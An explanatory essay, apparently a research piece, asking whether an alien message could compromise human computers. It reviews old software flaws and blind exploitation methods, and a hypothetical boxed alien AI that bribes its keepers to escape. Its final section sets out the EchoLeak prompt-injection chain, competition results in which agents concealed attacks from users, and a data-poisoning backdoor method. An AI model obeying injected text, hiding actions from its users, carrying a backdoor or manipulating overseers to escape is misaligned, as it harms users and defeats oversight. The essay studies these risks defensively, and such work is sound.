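A sender who can't deduce these facts has to observe them, most obviously by listening to our radio transmissions. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away today's transmissions could be detected in an hour of observation with the Square Kilometre Array's mid-frequency dishes in South Africa, which will soon be the best radio telescope humans have. Planetary radar, which astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets, would be detectable from 12,000 light years away, and NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, from 65 light years. The combined signal of the world's 4G phone networks would be detectable from only 4.0 light years, just short of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star.

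Detecting a transmission is much easier than reading it, because averaging reveals a weak signal but loses the message, as in Breakthrough Listen's files. To read a signal, the antenna has to collect enough energy during each bit to distinguish it from noise (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012, *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*). Signals that carry a lot of data are the hardest to read because they spread their power over a wide band.

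Television stations are much easier to detect than to read. Much of a traditional station's power goes into its carrier wave, a steady tone that mainly reveals that the station is on the air. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a square kilometre of antennas could pick up that tone from 50 light years away. The same antennas could pick up the wideband signals of phones and television from at most 0.03 light years, about 60 times the distance to Neptune. Because range increases only with the square root of the antenna area, a listener at Proxima Centauri would need at least 20,000 square kilometres of antennas, about the area of Slovenia. A civilization much richer than ours might build that, so distance does not make reading our signals impossible.

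The listener would also have to separate the signals of millions of phones and masts that use the same frequencies. At a typical phone wavelength of 15 centimetres, a listener at Proxima would need antennas spread over about 40 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to distinguish two masts a kilometre apart. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) describes how Earth's radio leakage has changed over the past 50 years from a few powerful broadcasts to a blend of phone masts, mobile devices and Wi-Fi. The paper proposes searching for the equivalent blend from other civilizations, without trying to pick out individual transmissions. Even a listener who could separate the transmissions would find many of them unintelligible because they are encrypted.

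Researchers disagree about how much an eavesdropper could learn from broadcasts. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) argues that extraterrestrials could learn a great deal from our radio and television, but concedes that they might detect distant signals without being able to decipher them. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) calculates that Australia's Parkes telescope could not detect Earth's television pictures even from Alpha Centauri. Even a perfect recording of every programme would be a poor guide to software. It might show people typing, but Leech notes that computers appeared in popular culture only superficially, and hardly at all before the 1980s. Sheikh and colleagues considered what an observer could infer from all our detectable signs together. Their examples, which include that we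 see visible light, live in cities and launch satellites, are far less specific than an instruction code.

The Deep Space Network may be a distant listener's best source of information about our computers, because its transmissions are narrow, powerful and meant for computers. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) found in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* that the Green Bank telescope could detect a typical transmission from about 23 light years away after 30 minutes of observation. By their formula, reading the signal bit by bit would take about 270 times Green Bank's collecting area, or roughly 2 square kilometres. NASA sometimes sends new software to its spacecraft, so someone listening at the right time could record machine code.

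Such a listener would need luck, because the network's beams covered about 15 per cent of the sky over 20 years. The beams mostly followed the plane of the planets' orbits, and an observer who saw Earth and Mars line up during that period would have had a 77 per cent chance of catching a transmission. Any code the listener recorded would also be written for a spacecraft's processor, which may have little in common with an astronomer's computer.

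### How old the target would be

Even an excellent listener faces a delay. In F-Secure's example, the attack arrived 50 years after the broadcasts that prompted it. A sender d light years away can target only flaws that last at least 2d years, though some flaws do last that long.

Programs all over the world use the software library libpng to decode PNG images. In February 2026, its maintainer, Cosmin Truta, announced that every version ever released had a buffer overflow. Truta (2026), in *libpng 1.6.55*, explains that the error is in a function that reduces the number of colours in a picture, that it had been there since the function's first version, and that it could possibly let an attacker run code.

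*CVE-2026-25646* (Underhill, 2026) describes the fault as nearly 30 years old. The function groups similar colours in a table and numbers them. It stores each colour's current number but later treats that number as the original, so it fails to remove colours it should. It keeps looking for more until it reads past the end of a 769-entry table. A picture that triggers the fault can comply fully with the PNG standard. The fault usually causes a crash, though an attacker who arranges memory carefully might be able to do more.

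If the flaw lasted 30 years, a sender up to 15 light years away could have used it. At 15 light years, they could have seen the software of 1996 in 2011, and their attack would have arrived in 2026, the year the flaw was repaired. About 50 stars are within that distance, out of at least 100 billion in the galaxy. Other old flaws found in 2026 give similar or smaller ranges.

| Flaw | Approximate age | Farthest possible sender | Stars within that distance |
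|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, in Linux | 9 years | 4.5 light years | 3 |
| CVE-2026-8932, in curl | 25 years | 12.5 light years | about 30 |
| Squidbleed, in Squid | 29 years | 14.5 light years | about 45 |
| CVE-2026-25646, in libpng | 30 years | 15 light years | about 50 |

Curl transfers files over the internet, and Squid is a proxy server, which passes web traffic between users and websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* explains that an attacker must already be a user of the computer to exploit Copy Fail, so it would not help an interstellar sender.

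These distances are upper limits. The sender would also have to predict everything around the flaw, such as the processor and the arrangement of memory, and those change faster. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) compared one version of the web server nginx on three releases of Debian, a type of Linux. The source code was the same, but the finished programs had different sizes and contained 206, 255 and 323 snippets of one kind useful to an attacker. A one-byte shift is enough to ruin an attack that relies on the snippets' exact positions, which is why Google's researchers had to rework their Pixel 9 exploit for the Pixel 10.

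Very old flaws may soon become rarer in working software, because AI has become good at detecting them. According to IANS's *Researchers Uncover ‘Squidbleed,’ 29-Year-Old Squid Proxy Flaw* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview spotted the Squid flaw almost immediately once someone had directed it to the right code. A researcher used an AI tool to find Copy Fail, and Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reports that the AI security company AISLE found the one in curl. If programmers start removing flaws within five years of introducing them, a sender would have to be less than 2.5 light years away to observe a flaw and get a signal back before it was fixed. No known star except the Sun is that close.

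### A listener in the solar system

The delay nearly disappears if the sender has a probe nearby. The radio engineer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that a civilization might make contact by sending one. Hippke and Learned list places where people have imagined such probes, including orbits around the Earth and the Moon, the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune, and a hole in the lunar surface. Nobody has found one. A probe near the Moon would receive our signals after little more than a second, with at least a billion times the power that would reach a listener at the nearest star.

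It could also pick up a lot of data that was never meant for the public. For *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) spent seven months scanning 39 geostationary satellites from a single site in California, using consumer equipment that costs about $600. Half of the satellite links they examined carried unencrypted internet traffic. *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*, a summary of the project, lists login details, company emails, phone calls and traffic from the control systems of power utilities and pipelines.

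The satellite companies use many protocols, some with little public documentation. Zhang and colleagues wrote software that could decode seven combinations of these protocols from the recorded signals alone, and they knew of no earlier public research on five of the seven. It helped that they already knew what an internet packet looks like. A probe's builders would have to work that out, but they could record signals for decades.

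Yudkowsky's argument is much more convincing for this kind of listener. Suppose it intercepts programs that people download over unencrypted links. A 100-kilobyte program contains 800,000 bits, many of which depend directly on the processor's instruction codes. From thousands of such programs, a very capable mind might reconstruct the instruction set, the system calls and the common libraries, all of which the distant sender lacked.

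### What a crash can reveal

A nearby probe might also be able to detect the results of its attempts. Leech's sender cannot tell a nearly correct attempt from a completely wrong one, so they have to get everything right at once. Feedback lets an attacker solve one part of the problem at a time, and Bittau and colleagues measured how much this helps.

"Hacking Blind" describes attacks on servers without a copy of the program. Each server had a buffer overflow and restarted after a crash. The attacker could see only whether the connection closed unexpectedly, so each attempt revealed at most one bit, indicating whether the server had crashed. The paper calls the method *Blind ROP*, after return-oriented programming.

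Many servers protect the return address with a *canary*, a secret number stored in front of it. If an overflow changes the canary, the server detects this and stops before using the altered address. An eight-byte canary has 256⁸ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. But the attacker can overwrite just the first byte, trying values from 0 to 255 until one doesn't cause a crash, then keep that value and move on to the next byte. This takes 128 attempts per byte on average, so about 1,000 for the whole canary.

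The same method defeats address randomization if the server keeps its addresses after a crash. With 28 bits of randomness, an attacker guessing blindly needs 134 million attempts on average, but Bittau and colleagues needed only 640 with this method.

Next, the attacker must find usable snippets in a program they have never seen. They write different addresses over the return address and watch the connection. Most addresses crash the server, but a few make it pause or carry on normally. The attacker can then place one of these harmless addresses after the address of an unknown snippet. If the server pauses or carries on as expected, the snippet ran without crashing. The attacker gradually identifies enough snippets to make the server send its own program over the network, and can then read the program instead of guessing.

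| Target | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Server written by a colleague, who kept the code secret | 1,950 | 5 minutes |
| MySQL database with the yaSSL encryption library | 3,851 | 20 minutes |
| nginx web server | 2,401 | 1 minute |

Leech remarked that an attack from space is one of the few threats against which "security through obscurity" works. Security specialists usually distrust this approach, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system is built. Bittau and colleagues found that keeping a program secret gave their servers little protection, because an attacker could learn something about the program from every crash. A sender in space never learns about the crashes, so secrecy does protect Leech's astronomers.

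Blind ROP still requires much more knowledge than an alien would start with. Bittau and colleagues knew the instruction set, the operating system and its system call numbers, and they had an input that triggered the overflow. They tested only simple stack overflows. The method also fails against servers that choose new addresses and a new canary after every crash. In principle, feedback could also help a sender discover the missing facts. If the sender could test instruction codes separately, finding five would take at most 1,280 attempts instead of about a trillion. But each code would need an effect that the sender could recognize, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

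Distance would also make the feedback very slow. A signal takes 8.4 years to travel to Proxima Centauri and back, so the 2,401 requests against nginx would take about 20,000 years if each one had to wait for the result of the last. The sender could save time by transmitting all 256 values for one byte of a canary at once. This would reveal the whole canary in eight round trips, or 67 years, if the server was still running and had not changed the canary. From the Moon, where a round trip takes 2.6 seconds, the 2,401 requests would take less than two hours.

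A probe might not be able to get any feedback from a SETI observatory, since a receive-only telescope transmits nothing when its software crashes. The probe might intercept staff conversations about the crash on an unencrypted satellite link, but that would be slow and unreliable. Phones and Wi-Fi devices routinely acknowledge the data they receive, so they would be far better targets than a telescope for a probe close enough to exchange signals with them.

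## Messages that define their own format

Nobody on Earth has a program that opens alien files. If a message arrives, people will have to write one, following whatever description the sender supplies. With such a *sender-defined format*, the sender decides how complicated the decoder has to be without seeing the computer it will run on. The firewall reply assumes instead that the sender is attacking existing software.

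In A Sign in Space, the 2023 rehearsal with a spacecraft orbiting Mars, 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio recordings, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). Decoding it took another year. In June 2024, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, solved it by treating the message's dots as the starting position of a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule.

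In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, DePaulis quotes the decoders' description of their method. They divided the grid into blocks of two by two cells. At each step, following instructions in the message's header, they moved a dot a quarter turn around its block if it was the only dot there, and otherwise left the block alone. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed a diagram of five amino acids, which lasted for only one step.

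The message's designers had hidden the picture so that the Chaffins had to write a simulator to see it. Some automata of this family can carry out any computation if the grid is large enough. A sender could therefore get people to build a general-purpose computer before they realize what it is.

### How much the format lets the sender decide

Formats differ in how much the sender controls the decoder's behaviour, and in whether the receiver can work out an upper limit on running time and memory before decoding starts.

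| Format | What the sender controls | Limit on time and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed raster of pixels | the value of each dot | follows from the message's length |
| Fields with declared lengths | the size and number of items | follows from the message's length if the decoder checks every field |
| Compression with back-references | what to copy, and how much | exists if the format limits each copy |
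| Opcodes | which operations run, in what order and with what settings | exists if there are no loops and each operation has a maximum cost |
| Programming language | the computation itself | the receiver has to impose one |

In a fixed raster, such as the SETI Decrypt Challenge, each bit is one dot, but the decoder's safety still depends on how it finds the rows. Turchin, in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, suggests that a sender could mark the end of each row with a run of ones, much as early television marked its lines. If a marker is missing, a decoder that copies dots until it finds one could run past the end of its buffer, as the caption parser did. Counting off 25 dots per row avoids this problem.

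A tiny message can require an enormous amount of memory if it declares large lengths. Eight bytes are enough to specify a picture four billion dots wide and four billion high. If the picture is uncompressed, the decoder can reject it at once, because the message would need at least one bit for each dot.

Compression removes that easy check. A *back-reference* replaces a repeated passage with a command to go back a certain distance in the output and copy a certain number of bytes. DEFLATE, the method used in ZIP and PNG files, allows at most 258 bytes per copy, and each command takes at least 2 bits. One byte can therefore hold at most four commands and produce at most 1,032 bytes, so a one-megabyte message cannot unpack to much more than a gigabyte. An alien format might have no such limit. A message could contain one byte followed by the command "copy everything so far" 40 times, which would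 produce about a trillion bytes.

Opcodes, like those in DNG photos, let the sender choose operations as well as data. *OpenZL* (2025) describes a compression system from Meta that tightly limits this choice. Each compressed file includes a description of how to unpack it, which can only link components from a vetted library in an order that never loops back. One universal decoder can read all these files, so engineers can introduce a new way of compressing data without distributing a new decoder.

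A decoder can be exploited even if its time and memory are limited. Samsung's decoder ran through its list of opcodes only once, but a fault in one operation was enough for an attack.

Because of the halting problem, no general method can predict how long a program in a full programming language will run, but the receiver can still stop it. Price, Bormann and colleagues (2003), in *Signaling Compression (SigComp)*, specified a system of this kind for the messages that set up mobile phone calls, which were too long for the slow connections of the time. The sender may compress a message by any method and can include the program for unpacking it. The receiver runs that program on a *virtual machine*, a computer that exists only in software. Surtees and West (2006), in *Signaling Compression (SigComp) Users' Guide*, explain that programmers can make the same machine unpack DEFLATE, LZW and many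 other kinds of compressed data.

Every SigComp receiver must offer at least 2,048 bytes of memory and at least 16 machine cycles for each bit of the message. A 500-byte message therefore gets at least 64,000 cycles, and an infinite loop stops when they run out. Each message also gets a fresh virtual machine, so a hostile program can't save data beyond its own message unless the application agrees to store it. Price and colleagues acknowledge that looping code can still do substantial damage if the receiver allows many cycles.

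An astronomer would find the limit harder to choose, since a harmless alien library might take a year of computing to unpack. But they could start with a low limit, then raise it and try again.

### Does decoding run alien code?

Hippke and Learned warn about complex messages because people will need computers to read them. They concede that someone could in principle examine any message on paper, but large diagrams, equations and algorithms would make this hopeless in practice. They are right that a computer would be needed, but it doesn't necessarily have to run anything the sender wrote. They count only easily printable images and plain text as simple. A billion-dot raster would be very hard to print, yet the program that displays it is no more complicated than one for a small picture.

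Hippke and Learned's TeX example shows that a notation for equations can also be a programming language. MathML, a notation for equations on web pages, isn't one, because it only describes the symbols and how they fit together. A sender who wanted to be understood could also use a notation that only describes. Hippke and Learned recommend that our own transmissions contain no code, only text, images and music in simple formats.

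Compression is the most practical reason given for expecting a message to contain code. But unpacking a compressed message runs alien code only if the sender supplies the unpacking program, as in SigComp. If the sender instead describes a method like DEFLATE, people write the program themselves, and its billions of steps are a few human-written loops running over and over.

Dullien would say that any input acts as a program for the software that reads it, so in a weak sense decoding any alien message runs alien code. Whether that code can do harm depends on what it can access. Hippke and Learned infer that the computer is at risk because it runs what the sender specified, without examining what that code could access.

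### What a program inside an emulator can reach

Suppose a message describes a computer with 65,536 memory cells and includes a program for it, and somebody writes an *emulator*, a program that imitates that computer. The emulator sets aside 65,536 bytes of its own memory to represent the cells. When the alien program has an instruction to store a 7 in cell 500, the emulator checks that cell 500 exists and writes 7 into the corresponding byte. The alien program has no instruction for opening a file or using the network, and no cell number refers to anything outside those bytes. It can carry out any computation that fits into its memory, but it can't change anything else on the computer running the emulator.

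To do more, it needs a fault in the emulator or a connection that people have given it to files, a network or a person who acts on its output. The known attacks with TeX used such a connection. In *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?*, Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla describe a virus they wrote that spread between TeX documents on Windows XP. They knew of no fault in TeX that would let a document break its restrictions, but the virus didn't need one because TeX can read and write files by design, and the most common Windows version did not restrict where it could write. The virus placed a script in the folder that Windows runs at login, and the script then infected the user's other TeX documents. On Unix systems, TeX could usually write only to the current folder and its subfolders, which limited what an attacker could do.

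Checkoway and colleagues also attacked websites that typeset TeX for visitors, and could read private files or write new ones on most of them. Filters for dangerous commands were largely useless because a TeX document can change which character marks the start of a command. The researchers could also tie up a server with an endless loop that takes very little code. An alien that invented the language could write that loop, but the Windows virus required the name of a particular folder and a script in a language that Windows could run.

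Emulators can also have faults. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, includes its own version of the SigComp virtual machine. Launchpad's *CVE 2010-2995* describes an off-by-one error (a miscount by one) in this version that caused a buffer overflow and might have let an attacker run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2010-2286* describes another flaw that let attackers put Wireshark into an infinite loop, even though the SigComp standard limits the number of cycles.

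Music files for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, contain a program for the console's processor, so music players on modern computers emulate that processor. In 2016, a security researcher showed that one Linux player did not properly check which memory the program accessed. The researcher's 416-byte file could read and change the player's own memory. It got around address randomization by searching that memory for a recognizable record. But it still relied on fixed distances between functions in a particular version of a system library, so an ordinary update was enough to make it crash.

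Some engineers nevertheless want more data to come with its own decoder. *AnyBlox* (Gienieczko, Kuschewski and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for databases, which could then read new formats without new software. The decoders are in WebAssembly, a portable machine language that isolates programs from the rest of the computer. Researchers have verified that WebAssembly's specification provides this isolation, but the guarantee holds only if the software implementing it is correct.

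Gienieczko and colleagues also considered checking each decoder before running it. A system called eBPF has a *verifier*, which is supposed to accept only programs that are certain to finish and to stay within their own memory. Bugs in verifiers have caused them to accept unsafe programs.

### What the sender gains

A program running on the receiving computer can make guesses much faster than a distant sender can transmit them. At ten attempts per second, trying every possibility for 35 bits of missing information took about a century. At a million attempts per second, a local program would need less than ten hours. It would also detect the results directly, without waiting years for a signal to travel back and forth.

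This speed is useless if the emulator has no faults, because every request for cell 70,000 fails and reveals nothing about the host computer. But if the programmer forgot to check the cell number, the alien program may receive a byte of the host's memory. The sender can write this request without knowing anything about the host, since they invented the cell numbers. Repeated requests might return some of the host's machine code, and a very capable program might begin to work out the instruction set from it.

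The firewall reply is therefore weaker against a sender-defined format, because the program could gather some of the missing information about its target on arrival. It would have to do all the analysis itself, and one bad memory write could crash the emulator before it finished. The Nintendo exploit and FORCEDENTRY both searched memory on the target, but their makers had studied the software beforehand. Nobody has shown that a program could do this with no prior knowledge of the target.

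The sender also influences which mistakes people make. Suppose the described computer uses 33-bit numbers. A programmer would probably store them as 64-bit numbers and cut off the excess bits after each calculation. If they forget once, an address may point outside the emulated memory. A description that sometimes counts from zero and sometimes from one makes off-by-one errors more likely, and lengths with no maximum make integer overflows more likely. The sender only needs to know that programmers make mistakes when a description is long and awkward.

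Even well-documented human formats lead to such mistakes. Gienieczko and colleagues mention that support for JSON, a widely used text format, gave the PostgreSQL database a serious vulnerability that was discovered more than five years later. An alien format would be new to everyone, and people might rush to decode it. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, expects governments and companies to compete to decode a message that might contain valuable knowledge, and warns that the race would reward speed over rigour. Garrett is warning about false interpretations, but programmers in a hurry also leave out checks.

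Provoking a mistake is much easier than exploiting it. Different teams would write different decoders, and the sender could not know which mistake each one had made. Some programming languages would also stop the decoder with an error message when it tried to read a cell that did not exist.

### Turchin's transmitted computer

In Carrigan's second scenario, people build what a readable message describes. Turchin describes how a sender could get them to do it, starting with only pictures. Anyone who can receive radio signals presumably knows what transistors, capacitors and resistors are. The sender would show photographs of these parts next to symbols for them, then use the symbols to draw the circuit of a very simple computer.

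Turchin suggests a *Post machine*, which works on a tape divided into cells and has only six commands. It can move left, move right, mark a cell, erase a mark, choose its next command according to whether the cell is marked, and stop. With enough tape and time, it can run any program. Its circuit needs only a few dozen transistors or logic elements. The sender transmits the circuit's design, then programs for the machine.

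A short program can emulate the hardware, so nobody would have to build it. Turchin expects the emulated machine to perform trillions of operations per second. That is too optimistic for a single Post machine, which has to run its steps one after another and move along the tape cell by cell to reach stored data. But Turchin also mentions that the machine's first program could describe a faster computer.

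A Post machine would be a poor choice for a sender who hoped to exploit a fault in the emulator, because an emulator with only six commands leaves little room for error, except in how it handles the end of the tape. Turchin's attack needs no such fault, because the sender presents the program as an artificial intelligence and persuades people to run it and give it data about the outside world.

The recipients are still only decoding when they turn bits into pictures, pictures into a circuit diagram and the diagram into an emulator. They can store and study the programs indefinitely, and deliberate execution begins only when they run one.

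A compressed library is a harder case, because people may have to run the sender's unpacking program to read any of it. But that program needs only the compressed data, some memory and somewhere to write the output. If it appears to need internet access, a laboratory or a conversation with its operators, it is doing something other than unpacking.

The sender might tempt people to run the AI by promising medical cures, power over rivals or protection from another civilization. Turchin thinks the number of recipients matters more than the bait. If tens of thousands of people have the message, somebody will run the AI out of curiosity, and governments may run it because they fear a rival already has.

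Turchin estimates that the seed of a self-improving AI might be only hundreds of kilobytes, which Carrigan's link could deliver in about a minute. Garrett cites Brian McConnell's suggestion that a message might contain software from another civilization comparable to a large language model. If that software took up 500 gigabytes, the same link would need about 15 months to deliver it. Turchin considers the whole scenario unlikely, mainly because he thinks other civilizations are probably very rare, and he does not propose banning SETI.

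### Whether to read the message

Hippke and Learned's case against containment involves a program that people run on purpose. They imagine running the AI from the galactic library on a computer in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs to destroy it if necessary. Researchers would have to talk to the AI to benefit from running it. It might offer a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 per cent more computing power, or make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out.

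That is true only if the experiment continues indefinitely and the chance of escape does not keep shrinking. With a constant 1 per cent chance each year, the AI would have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within a century. If its keepers destroyed the box after one year, its chance would have been 1 per cent. The argument also does not apply to people who only display pictures from the message and never start the AI.

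According to the paper's abstract, someone unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy a complex message. Hippke and Learned would still read it, because they think the potential benefit is very large.

Garrett also opposes leaving a message unread, and is more concerned that people might misunderstand harmless information or act on a wrong decoding. The revised Declaration of Principles, which the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 2026, requires scientists to record any information content when they confirm a detection, and encourages them to share their data and code. Garrett expects the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, will usually be widely available before anyone understands the content. Destroying the message may therefore be impossible. Hippke and Learned acknowledge that containment is impossible if the signal repeats and amateurs can receive it.

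## Language models and other learned systems as decoders

If a message from another civilization became public, many people trying to read it would probably give it to a language model. A language model is a *learned decoder*, a trained model used to interpret data. Its developers feed it huge numbers of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is mostly right, rather than writing down the rules it follows.

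A conventional parser has separate code for each part of a file. Unless the format is itself a programming language, a caption can take control of the parser only through a bug. A language model instead processes everything as one sequence of words and word fragments, called tokens, and calculates which token is likely to come next. That sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the document to be summarized. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the model treats all of it as potential instructions. Developers train models to give the rules and the user priority over the document, but the right wording can overcome this learned tendency.

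A model given deceptive input still performs a fixed kind of arithmetic and produces a label or some text. This does not corrupt memory, so any harm depends on what people or other programs do with the output. Ordinary parsers usually process the data before the model does, and they can have bugs, as the Pixel 9's audio decoder did.

### Inputs that mislead a classifier

A classifier sorts its inputs into categories, such as "signal" and "interference". An *adversarial input* is one altered, often very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google made changes to a photo of a panda that were too small for anyone to notice, and an image classifier labelled the altered photo a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

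Goodfellow's explanation was that many tiny changes add up. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 262,144 pixels in a picture by a weight of either +1 or −1 and add up the results. If noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 5. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the pixels with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and lower the others by the same amount, which shifts the total by about 2,621. Real classifiers are more complicated, but anyone who has the weights can calculate which way to move each pixel.

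Attackers who don't have a model's weights can train a substitute model. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this in 2016 with a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They sent it pictures of handwritten digits, trained their own model on its answers, and crafted adversarial inputs for that model. MetaMind's classifier got 84 per cent of them wrong. The attack worked because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. The researchers needed to know what the classifier was for and to see its answers. An interstellar sender would not get those answers.

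### What a misled classifier would cost SETI

Croft (2026), in *The Robots are Coming*, describes how Breakthrough Listen uses machine learning to reduce the number of detections people have to check. In a search of 97 galaxies, software that groups similar interference together removed 93 per cent of the false hits. Another search narrowed about 100 billion snippets of data to about 20,000 for people to look at. Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025), in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations*, point out that such searches are difficult because the best guess is that an alien signal would resemble human transmissions, which are the main thing the software has to reject.

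Nobody has a confirmed alien signal to train on, so researchers train detectors on simulated signals added to real recordings. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, tested how a detector handles signals that look different from the simulations. Imran took a public design from a 2021 competition that used Breakthrough Listen data, trained the detector once, and then added 15,000 artificial signals to recordings from Green Bank, using ten signal shapes at five brightness levels each.

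The detector found 55 per cent of the signals in the competition's own data, but practically none of the pulsed signals that Imran added. It mistook one type of interference, a steeply drifting line, for a signal 63 per cent of the time at the brightness where it made the most errors. The detection rate for a narrow line like those in the training data fell from 59 to 9 per cent when the line became eight times as bright, and Imran could not explain why.

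The false alarms had a clearer cause. This detector received only recordings of the star, without the comparison recordings made while the telescope pointed elsewhere, so it had information about a signal's shape but not about where it came from. Some other SETI systems use both sets of recordings.

Imran did not craft any of these signals to exploit the detector's weights, so a sender who knew nothing about the detector could accidentally send a signal that falls in one of its blind spots. Deliberately changing individual pixels would be much harder, because the sender would have to control the recorded values despite the noise.

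A detector like this outputs a score, so misleading it does not give anyone control of the computer. But it may make the astronomers waste time on interference or miss a real signal. A miss can be permanent because, as Croft notes, some telescopes produce too much raw data to keep, and real-time systems delete whatever they reject. Croft recommends keeping a small sample of the rejected data to find out what the filters are missing.

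A hostile sender would have little reason to hide from the detector, since a harmful message does nothing until somebody notices it.

### Text that a language model follows

*Prompt injection* is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The text may be in an email, a web page or a code comment. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking when the target is an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

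EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that starts with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. The email asks for confidential project details as if addressing a person, and this wording got it past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. It also says not to mention the email in the reply, citing compliance.

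The employee doesn't have to open the email. When they later ask Copilot a question about their work, Copilot searches their mail for relevant material and adds the attacker's email to its input. It then follows the email's instructions and puts the confidential details into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.

Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but it missed links whose address comes at the end of the text, like a footnote. The chat window then tried to load the linked image automatically, which would send the details to whoever owned the address. The window could load images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service that was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received.

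Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email could make the feature search the user's inbox and send data to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's security software might never have detected it.

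The EchoLeak researchers had to know which links Copilot removed, which sites it trusted and how to phrase a request in English, but they did not need any memory addresses or processor instructions. BLASTPASS was built for one phone model running one version of iOS, whereas a single injected email can work on many victims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes that compromises every agent that summarizes it.

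### How often current models resist

In a public competition organized by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 attempts, about 3 per cent, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent also concealed the attack from its user.

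The contestants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Some of their strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Others were much more specific, and the researchers published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 compares two ways of measuring resistance to attacks. The first uses 1,804 known attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The second uses an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario.

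| Model | Success per attempt, known attacks | Success per attempt, trained attacker | Scenarios where the trained attacker succeeded | The same, with an extra filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the known attacks but much worse against the trained attacker, so a low score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how a model will fare against a determined opponent. The attacker had been trained on older models and never on Fable 5.1, so what it learned carried over to the new model. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact task or get so many attempts. The extra filter checks incoming data for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

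Other tests give very different figures. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, some of them several years old, on long command-line jobs with malicious instructions hidden in, for example, file names, configuration files and program output. On average, 19.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's software. The article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

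### What training data can carry

An attacker can also influence a model before anyone uses it, by *poisoning* its training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how many malicious documents an attack needs.

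Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only about one in 620,000 of the largest models' training tokens.

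The attacker only needs to get the documents into the model's training data and, later, the trigger into its input, without knowing the model's weights or size. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. There, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

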